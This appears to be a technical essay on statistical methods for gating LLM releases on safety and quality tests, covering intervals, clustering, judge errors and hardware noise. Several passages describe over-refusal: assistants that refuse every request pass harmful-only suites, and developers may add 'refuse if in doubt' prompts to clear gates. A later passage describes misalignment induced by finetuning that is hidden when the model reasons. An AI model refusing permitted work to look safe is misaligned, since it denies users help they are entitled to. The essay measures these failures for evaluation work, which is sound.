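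*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends that domain experts help write the reference answers and that teams specify who designs, runs and reviews the tests, for example by separating developers from an independent validation group. It also proposes turning testers' successful attacks into permanent test cases. For the support assistant, the privacy specialist could decide what counts as a leak, and a developer whose change has just failed should not be the one to remove the safety label.

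In the framework's privacy cases, the tester plants fictitious names and addresses in the data the assistant can reach, tries to extract them, and searches the answers for those exact strings. A match is a failure, with almost no room for dispute. Code can also check many other hard limits, for example by detecting calls to a forbidden tool. A judge is needed for questions like whether advice was dangerous, but it can fail a safe answer, so a person should confirm its verdict before the block becomes final. The cases should run at the temperature and reasoning setting that customers get, partly because a change in safety may be hard to see when the model reasons first.

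Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models, and some prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. In one test, a database function passed one day and failed a security check the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change by the provider, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure. They found that their thresholds, which they describe as intuitive, needed more work, and they leave open how many runs are enough.

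Some overrides will be legitimate, for instance when the candidate contains an urgent security repair and the failed case also fails on the baseline. The author of the change should not approve the override, and the record should include the failed answer, how often the case failed on reruns of each version, the reason for the exception and its expiry date. Deleting the case or removing its label has the same effect as an override and should need the same approval. If the team overrides the gate every week, either the gate's cases are too unstable to block a build or the product has a fault that nobody is fixing.

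### Judging safety by a failure rate

The rival view is that a team should estimate how often safety fails and decide what rate it can accept, because no test can show that a system whose answers vary at random will never fail. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates the chance of refusal on each prompt and updates the estimate after every answer. It starts by assuming that most prompts have a very high or a very low chance of refusal, which puts the estimated chance of failure at 25% after one refusal, 4.5% after ten and 0.5% after a hundred. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly argues for estimating how many failures to expect under sustained use, because one answer may not be representative.

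A gate based on this view is a non-inferiority rule for safety. The candidate passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below a limit chosen in advance. The table shows the test size needed for a 1% limit and a 95% bound.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a system failing 0.5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 22% |
| 1 | 473 | about 32% |
| 2 | 628 | about 39% |

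This rule allows an occasional failure, but in practice it is stricter than the veto. A system with a 0.5% failure rate, half the limit, passes the 40-case veto 82% of the time but fails each of these three tests more often than not. No candidate could pass this rule on 40 cases. The veto, like a detected-drop rule, is easier to pass on a small suite. This gives teams a reason to keep the suite small, since each new safety case can only make a block more likely.

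AI developers release models with failure rates above zero. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break its usage rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic released it anyway, and noted that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved the results. A rule that blocks release on any safety failure would have stopped these releases, which Anthropic considered acceptable. However, these are broad tests of a general-purpose model, weighed alongside many others, so a support team can't use them to decide what to do about a known leak.

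Defenders of the veto respond that a 2.5% failure rate on 40 cases could mean that every case fails occasionally, or that one case fails every time. A case that fails every time is an ordinary bug that any customer can trigger by asking the right question, and an average over cases hides it. Estimating a separate rate for each case avoids this problem but requires many more runs.

People who want a harmful answer can also ask again. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 41% of the time. In Larsen's data, among requests that a model had fully answered at least once in 20 runs, the median expected number of attempts before success was two. A failure rate per answer therefore understates the risk from a persistent user, though a team could set its limit per user instead.

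Supporters of a rate can fairly object that a veto leaves the tolerance for failure in place but unstated. A team that runs 40 cases once has accepted any risk too rare to appear in 40 answers. A veto on each change is reasonable for leaks that code can detect and that the product's design should make impossible. For harmful advice, where refusals vary and somebody has to judge the wording, the larger nightly or release suite can support a rate with a bound, and the quick suite can keep a veto on the few worst cases.

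### When refusing everything passes the gate

An assistant that refuses every request passes a safety suite made only of harmful requests. A developer whose build is blocked can therefore add instructions such as "refuse if in doubt" to the prompt until the failures stop. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that its safety metric counts polite refusals as safe and so cannot detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

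*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. When the requests were in an unusual format, one model refused 99% of both kinds, so it was no longer distinguishing between them. With ordinary wording, the same model had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. A second model, given the unusual format, refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. The first model would look safer than the second if only the harmful requests were counted.

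Across models, the refusal rate on harmless requests is also a poor guide to safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. A particular change can still improve one measure at the expense of the other. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), an existing safety method produced a high refusal rate on harmful requests but often led to many more refusals of harmless ones. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on harmful requests while refusing 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which it describes as still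 acceptable.

Teams can fix this by giving each safety case a harmless twin. For example, a customer asks for somebody else's address in one case and for the address on their own account in the other. The assistant must refuse the first request and answer the second. Teams can borrow the format from TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, two public collections that *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses because they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones.

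The twins should not have their own veto, because that would double the number of cases that can block a build by chance. An unnecessary refusal usually wastes some of a customer's time, so the team can treat the twins as a slice with its own pass rate and block the build when a test detects a drop. With 40 twins, a sign test at the 5% level blocks when five newly fail and none improve. If a prompt change makes the assistant refuse another 15% of harmless requests, the gate will detect it about three times in four. If the increase is 5%, the gate will detect it only about one time in twenty, and the team will need more twins or the nightly suite to see it.

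## Whether the intervals hold for small suites

The detected-drop and non-inferiority rules both rely on a confidence interval, so their error rates are right only if a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the usual formula and the bootstrap do so on suites of thousands of cases. Both methods can give intervals that are too narrow on a build suite, which has tens or hundreds of cases, nearly all of which pass.

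### What the suite stands for

The right interval depends on what the team wants to know. If the team cares only about these 200 cases, perhaps because each one is a past bug that must not return, the interval should include only answer noise. If the cases stand for everything customers might ask, the interval should also include case-sampling noise. Miller takes the second view and treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

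The choice can change the gate's decision. Assume again that answer noise alone changes 6% of the support assistant's verdicts. For these exact cases, the standard error of the change is √(0.06 / 200), or 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for wider use. The two-sided 95% interval for the measured 4-point drop is then about −7.4 to −0.6 points, so a detected-drop gate blocks the candidate. The interval for wider use is −8.3 to +0.3 points, so the gate passes the candidate. The evidence that the candidate is worse is fairly strong for these 200 cases but weaker for customers in general.

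Answer noise can be large even when the cases never change. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified using three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run selected, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

Intervals from resampling apply to wider use only if the cases are a fair sample of that use, and suites built from past bugs and known edge cases rarely are. Suppose edge cases make up half the suite but only a tenth of real conversations. A candidate that loses 8 points on edge cases and nothing elsewhere drops 4 points on the suite but only 0.8 points in real conversations. Adding cases in the same proportions narrows the interval, but it stays centered near 4 points rather than 0.8. To estimate the loss customers will see, the team has to draw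 cases from real traffic or weight the existing ones to match it.

### Simulated suites of 3 to 100 cases

Checking how often an interval contains the true pass rate requires knowing that rate, so statisticians use simulated data. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula on large samples.) For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases. They then computed intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

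The usual formula and the bootstrap both had poor coverage on small suites, even with 10,000 redraws for each bootstrap interval. With 100 cases, the formula's 95% interval still contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should.

Those figures average over all pass rates, and the formula does worst at the high rates typical of build suites. When every case passes, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width. The bootstrap has the same problem, because every redraw from 40 passes is another 40 passes. If the assistant's true pass rate is 98%, all 40 cases pass about 45% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. At that pass rate, the formula's 95% interval contains the true rate only about 55% of the time.

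Other simulations gave similar results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that with high pass rates and fewer than 50 cases, 95% intervals often covered the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes as little as 60%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) studied computer-operating agents, which usually get only three attempts at each task setup. Because the agents almost always succeed or fail on many setups, the formula's interval covered the true rate only 25% of the time.

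The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the collapse. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the measured score lies within z of those standard errors. With p̂ for the measured pass rate, the two ends of the interval are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For 40 passes out of 40, with z = 1.96, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n / (n + z²), which is 40 / 43.84, or 91.2%. (The limit of about 7% given earlier for the failure rate after 40 clean runs is lower than 8.8% because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.)

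A simple Bayesian method treats every pass rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. After S passes in n cases, the pass rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. For 40 passes out of 40, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 91.4% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method and Wilson's both had close to the right coverage at every size. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the stated level, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

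With 200 cases, the choice matters much less. For the candidate's 176 passes, Wilson gives 82.8% to 91.8% and the usual formula gives 83.5% to 92.5%. The paper's full title warns against the formula below "a few hundred" cases, but Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no cut-off because the number of cases the formula needs to be reliable depends on the data. They recommend the better methods for suites of any size because these take almost no extra effort and do no worse on large suites. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their advice suggests.

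### When few verdicts change

A paired comparison depends on the cases whose verdicts changed, and a suite of 200 cases may have only five such cases. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions, and every non-Bayesian interval they tried had poor coverage on small suites. Their preferred Bayesian method models the correlation between the two sets of results, but it takes more code than a Wilson interval.

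The exact sign test, which treats each changed verdict as a fair coin toss, needs no approximation. Under a 5% rule, it did not block the support assistant's candidate, although the bootstrap narrowly did. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends this test, under the name "exact one-sided McNemar test", for detecting whether changes that make a model cheaper to run have also made it worse.

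The next table compares the two methods on 200 cases with no drop tolerated. The percentages show how often chance alone would block a build, given the number of changed verdicts.

| Changed verdicts | Bootstrap blocks at | Chance of that | Sign test blocks at | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 losses | 6.3% | never | 0% |
| 5 | 5 losses | 3.1% | 5 losses | 3.1% |
| 10 | 8 losses | 5.5% | 9 losses | 1.1% |
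| 20 | 14 losses | 5.8% | 15 losses | 2.1% |

With 20 changes, no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, so a team has to choose between 5.8% (14 or more losses) and 2.1% (15 or more). The bootstrap requires only slightly too little evidence here, and the stricter sign test misses more real drops. If 70% of changes are losses, as with a true 4-point drop, the 14-loss threshold detects the drop 61% of the time and the 15-loss threshold detects it 42% of the time.

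The bootstrap is less trustworthy when fewer cases change result. On the 40 safety cases, three new failures and no gains were enough for it to block the build. But if each change were equally likely to be a failure or a gain, all three would be failures one time in eight.

A non-inferiority rule needs an interval, which the sign test does not give. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared many paired intervals on simulated and real data. For pass-or-fail results with one run per case, it recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, whose coverage was at least 90% in every condition tested. Another method gave narrower intervals on average, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case.

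The Bonett–Price interval applies the earlier paired formula after adding one loss and one gain to the data, which raises the number of cases by two. For the support assistant, it gives one-sided bounds of about −7.8 and −0.2 points, compared with −7.65 and −0.35 without the adjustment. If both versions pass all 200 cases, the lower bound is about −1.2 points instead of zero, so a perfect score no longer satisfies a margin smaller than about 1.2 points.

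If the gate runs each case several times, the differences can be fractions, and the sign test ignores their size. Chandrahas's library includes a permutation test that accounts for size. It randomly reverses the sign of each case's difference many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as extreme as the real one. With 12 cases or fewer, it tries every combination of signs.

### Cases that share a question or a document

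All these methods assume the cases are independent. Suppose the assistant's 200 cases are 40 customer questions in five phrasings each. If a prompt change makes the assistant misread one question, it will probably fail all five phrasings, and the gate will count one fault as five. Ten questions about the same refund document cause the same problem. Statisticians call a group of related cases like this a cluster.

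Miller gives a standard error that allows for clusters. For a comparison of two versions, write dᵢ for the difference on case i and d̄ for the average difference. The formula is

(1/n) × √( Σ over clusters ( Σ over cases in the cluster (dᵢ − d̄) )² ).

The inner sum adds the differences within each cluster before squaring. If the cases in a cluster tend to change together, these sums are large, and so is the standard error.

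Suppose the 14 losses in the running example are all five phrasings of each of two questions and four phrasings of a third, and the 6 gains are all five phrasings of one question and one phrasing of another. The standard error is then 4.8 points instead of 2.2, and the one-sided upper bound rises from −0.35 to +3.8 points. The gate no longer comes close to blocking the candidate, which is reasonable, since three questions went worse and two went better.

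The correction varies a lot between tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger.

The bootstrap can make the same correction by redrawing whole clusters, so each redraw takes 40 questions with all their phrasings. It has to redraw at every level where results could have come out differently. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* simulated a suite of scenarios, each with several configurations and repeated runs. Redrawing only the runs gave 17% coverage, redrawing runs and configurations gave 56%, and redrawing all three levels gave 95%.

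But redrawing clusters works badly when there are few of them. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates they came from was reduced from test to test.

| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when redrawing whole templates |
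|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about the same width throughout, while the real spread more than tripled. With 40 software tasks from two repositories, intervals built by resampling whole repositories contained the true value 53% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because every resample drew that same repository.

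Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how alike results are within a cluster. On the mathematics problems, ρ was about 0.74, so ten problems per template multiplied the variance by 7.7, and 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. For the software tasks, ρ was typically about 0.03, so concentrating them in a few repositories increased the variance less.

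A team with few clusters can estimate ρ from earlier results and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, this restored coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%. With the same correction, coverage was as low as 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu says that the formulas are standard and that the paper's contribution is to check how well they predict the spread of real scores.

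Those tests concern the score of one system. For a regression gate, the team has to estimate ρ from the differences between versions, which it can calculate from stored results of past builds. Pairing cancels much of the effect of questions that are hard for both versions, but it does not help if a change breaks every phrasing of a question. If ρ for the differences is 0.5, 40 questions in five phrasings give about as much precision as 67 independent cases, and 100 questions in two phrasings about as much as 133. Both suites have 200 cases and cost the same to run, so a team that wants more precision should write new questions before it rewords old ones.

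### Null runs and planted drops

A team can also test its whole gate by running it on pairs of versions whose true difference is known. Runs on two identical versions show how often the gate raises a false alarm, and runs where the team has deliberately made the new version worse show how often it catches a real drop. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checked its statistical test in both ways in simulation before using any computing time on models.

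Kaplan (2026) did this with real models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures whether further training changes a model's behavior on questions unrelated to that training. One set of 30 questions, each in six phrasings, tests whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs. Another model classified the answers, and Kaplan computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

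In the null runs, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On the resource questions, 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected at a 5% error rate. But this is a fairly rough check, because a gate with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce two or fewer false alarms in 40 runs more than one time in five.

Kaplan planted the changes by training models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data. Each was compared with a version of the same model trained only on correct answers. The table shows how much the share of acceptable answers to the resource questions changed for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers.

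| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model gave an acceptable answer about 95% of the time and its results varied little, so the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, and in a second model that does not reason, a change had to be between 6.5 and 11 points to have the same chance of being detected. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

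The model trained on 75% harmful answers passed a fairly sensitive test with reasoning on and was 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut the measured loss at the same share of harmful answers from about 21 points to 5. A narrow interval is therefore valid only for the settings the gate used.

The handling of unfinished answers also affected the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any answer in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, and asked again. When a later experiment cut the reasoning off and made the model answer, a loss of about 4 points appeared at the 75% level, even with a long reasoning allowance. A gate that retries timeouts without reporting them could hide a loss in the same way.

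The study covers two small open models, mostly with one training run at each level, and editing a prompt is a much milder change than retraining a model on harmful advice. These effects may therefore differ in size for a support assistant.

Earlier, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used the same approach to compare ways of running models more efficiently. One of the null comparisons used a faster text-generation method that in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. During development, nonzero readings exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. The planted losses were about twice as large as earlier measurements had predicted, partly because the new test included harder problems. A team should therefore measure a planted drop on its own suite, even if it knows the size of that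 drop on another suite.

For the support assistant, running the baseline ten times gives 45 pairs to compare and requires 2,000 answers. The pairs share runs, so they are less informative than 45 separate null runs. Null runs also can't reveal a clustering problem. When the same version answers twice, the results differ only because of answer noise, which is usually independent even between phrasings of one question. A real change tends to affect all the phrasings together, so a gate that ignores clusters can pass every null run and still raise too many false alarms on harmless edits.

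The team can expose that problem by planting drops one whole question at a time. It can take stored baseline results, change every phrasing of a few randomly chosen questions to a failure and every phrasing of some others to a pass, and count how often the gate blocks. This tests only the statistics. A deliberately weakened prompt, like the one suggested for checking a non-inferiority rule, also tests the cases and the graders.

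### Differences in the machines

An interval does not account for differences in how the two versions ran. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest change the test could detect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent installs software and runs programs as part of each task. Anthropic kept the model, the tasks and the surrounding program the same and varied the computing resources, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits to no limits.

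The score rose by 6 points between the two extremes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain. Up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer tasks crashed but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, so the suite became easier. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model service, but did not measure the effect.

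A difference between the machines used for the two runs shifts the whole comparison in one direction, so adding cases does not average it out. Suppose the stored baseline ran on a machine that added 3 points to its score, and the new build is unchanged. If 10% of verdicts change, a one-sided 5% gate with 200 cases blocks the build about 38% of the time. With 800 cases, it blocks the build about 85% of the time, because the larger suite detects the machine difference more reliably. If the new build had run on the better machine instead, the same 3 points could hide a real loss.

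Anthropic recommends running every evaluation on identical hardware where possible, and being skeptical of leads of less than 3 points between published scores unless the setups match. Identical hardware is easier to arrange for a build gate than for a public leaderboard, because one team controls both runs. The gate can send each case to the baseline and the candidate within minutes of each other, with the same memory limits, time limits and number of parallel jobs, and alternate which version goes first. A slow hour at the model provider then affects both versions about equally. The gate should also report crashed containers separately from wrong answers, so that someone can check whether the machine failed or the candidate needs more memory than it will have in production.

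## When the grader makes mistakes

The intervals and tests described so far treat every verdict as correct, but judges make mistakes. The same error rate can make a hard safety gate useless but barely affect a comparison between two versions.

### How a judge's errors change the failure rate

Write R for the true failure rate, t for the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f for the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The judge then reports a failure rate of

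tR + f(1 − R).

Suppose the support assistant gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on safety-labelled cases, and the judge has t = 85% and f = 2%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge catches 85 of them. It also fails 198 of the 9,900 safe answers. The reported failure rate is 2.8%, and about 70% of the reported failures are false.

A hard gate on 40 cases then blocks about 68% of builds, compared with 33% with a judge that made no mistakes. It would block about 55% of builds even if the assistant never gave a harmful answer. This happens even though the judge is right about 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge for a safety gate. When nearly every answer is safe, f matters most.

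Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

R = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

Here that is (2.83% − 2%) / 83%, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction works on an average over many answers. It doesn't show which failures are false, so it does not help a gate that blocks on a single failure. It is also too coarse for 40 cases, where the corrected failure rate is −2.4% with no reported failures, 0.6% with one and 3.6% with two.

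A fixed bar has a different problem, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes: raw verdicts make weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates any pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. If the support assistant's judge wrongly failed 6% of good answers instead of 2%, a true pass rate of 92% would appear as about 88%, and a 90% bar would usually block an assistant whose true pass rate was above the bar.

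### Comparing two versions under one judge

If t and f are the same for the baseline and the candidate, the constant part of the error cancels in a comparison:

reported change = (t − f) × true change.

With t − f = 0.83, a true 4-point drop appears as 3.3 points. If 10% of verdicts still change, a detected-drop rule on 200 cases catches the drop about 44% of the time instead of 56%. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 550 cases instead of 380.

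The shrinkage makes a non-inferiority rule too lenient. A candidate that is worse by exactly the 5-point margin should pass 5% of the time, but its measured loss averages 4.15 points, so it passes about 10% of the time with 200 cases and about 19% with 800. Multiplying the margin by t − f, which reduces it to 4.15 points, restores the 5% rate.

The judge's errors don't cancel if its error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose a rewritten prompt raises the true failure rate from 8% to 12%, but also makes the wrong answers sound so confident that the judge catches only half of them. The reported failure rate falls from 8.6% to 7.8%, so a 4-point drop in the true pass rate looks like a small improvement. Adding cases would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A harmless edit can also look like a regression. If the new style raised f from 2% to 5% and changed nothing else,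 the reported pass rate would drop by about 2.8 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found differences like these when two judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, t − f with one judge was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With the other judge, it was 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. Applying a single correction to both models could confidently favor the wrong one. The judges were more consistent on mathematics questions, but one judge's raw verdicts still put one model 4.6 points ahead when the other was actually ahead by 0.3 points.

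A shared correction can make the comparison less accurate because it divides any mismatch by t − f. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where t − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. A team can guard against this by having people label answers from both versions and comparing the judge's error rates on each. Fiedler says a correction should be shared only if the confidence interval for the difference in t − f includes zero, but that meeting this condition isn't enough to justify sharing it.

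People often skip that check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. On the human-labelled pairs, the judge caught 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. In none of the labelled pairs were both reviewers human, and the paper calls its use of the same error rates for such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

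### Estimating the judge's errors from human labels

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the correction into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a limit α. People label a small set of answers, which gives estimates of t and f, and the judge marks a much larger set. The test first converts the limit into the rate the judge would report for a system exactly at the limit:

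α′ = f + (t − f)α.

It then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty. With n answers marked by the judge, and m₁ bad and m₀ good answers in the human-labelled set, the system passes if its reported failure rate is below

α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ).

The three terms under the square root account for the limited number of judged answers, the uncertainty in t and the uncertainty in f. With the factor 1.645, a system at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing.

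Suppose the limit for the support assistant is a 12% failure rate. People label 200 answers and find 16 failures, and the judge marks 2,000 other answers. The threshold is about 9.4%. The table shows how often an assistant with a true failure rate of 8% would pass, using the same judge as before.

| Evidence | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | about 55% |
| 200 human labels and 2,000 judged answers | about 68% |
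| 2,000 judged answers, with t and f known exactly | over 99% |

Most of the judge's potential benefit disappears because the team has to estimate t and f. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap" and found it in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a model's answers. Their method was considerably better than human labels alone at recognising a system below the limit when the judges were good, but worse when they were poor.

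Prediction-powered inference, a rival method, usually did better than Feng and colleagues' method. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's failure rates on the large and small sets, so it needs no separate estimates of t and f. Feng and colleagues accept their method's lower statistical power because knowing t and f helps a team see what is wrong with its judge.

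They also describe the 5% error rate as guaranteed, but their theorem includes extra error terms that shrink only as the numbers of labels and judged answers grow. With 16 labelled failures, 5% is an approximation, and it is weakest when failures are rare, as they are in safety testing. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, then by their formula the judge in the example would do worse than human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. It would help only if it wrongly failed no more than about one good answer in a thousand.

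Human labels also give less precision than a team might expect. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels, split equally between right and wrong answers, narrow the 95% interval for the corrected pass rate to 10 points, however many answers the judge marks. They suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then concentrating on whichever kind narrows the interval more. Wrong answers are harder to find. At a 1% failure rate, a team would have to read about 2,000 answers to find 20. Deliberately damaging the prompt produces failures faster, but the judge may catch these more easily than natural ones.

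*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the estimate more accurate when there are few labels by restricting t and f to ranges estimated from the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, but the estimate becomes biased if the true rates lie outside those ranges. Estimating separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

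### Errors that more cases cannot reduce

A standard error computed from one judge's verdicts doesn't account for how the score might change with another reasonable judge or another wording of the grading prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation. With a gap of that size, a reported standard error of 2 points would become 4.3 to 6.7 points.

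The safety data were 141 answers from four models, which three judges marked. Messing divided the variance of the average score among its sources:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between cases | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt's wording | 12.4% |

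Using more cases doesn't reduce the first of these. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, coverage fell to 78% because the intervals had narrowed around that judge's average. On the safety data, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

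These figures overstate the problem for a regression gate. A judge that is equally strict with both versions lowers both scores by the same amount, so its strictness doesn't change the difference between them. Messing also notes that the wider intervals are too cautious if the judges are fixed. A judge's tendency to favour one version over the other does affect the difference, but Messing's analysis doesn't separate out this error.

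Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measures exactly this, using 350,000 judgments by nine judges. Most of the tests covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each. With one run per answer, the error variance of a system's score, relative to the other systems, has the form

A / cases + B / judges + C / (cases × judges).

A is the variance from systems doing better on some cases than on others, B is the variance from judges favouring different systems, and C is the remaining variance. Since the B term does not contain the number of cases, adding cases cannot reduce it.

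Anand expresses the result as reliability, the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between systems. By convention, 0.8 is good enough. The table shows the highest reliability that one judge could reach on each of three public test sets if the number of cases were unlimited.

| Test set | Estimated from all nine judges | Estimated from the six current judges |
|---|---|---|
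| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, so the right-hand column is closer to what a team would get today. Current judges are good enough to rank these systems on two of the three sets. But two versions of one assistant are usually much more alike than these systems are, and small differences are harder to separate from the judge's preferences.

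The results also depend on how the team asks judges to grade. Those scores came from a general 0-to-5 rubric. When Anand instead asked judges which of two answers was better, the limit for one judge rose to 0.986, though that experiment had only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a team would have to run each comparison in both orders. Preferences also don't produce a pass rate to compare with a fixed threshold. For scores, switching to MT-Bench's own grading template, which has a wider scale and some reference answers, cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

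Anand also found a fault that could spoil null runs. The service that relayed calls to the judges was caching responses, and at first 99.8% of repeated requests returned a stored answer. A team that measured its judge's consistency through such a service would find almost no variation, even if the judge's answers varied with the cache turned off.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

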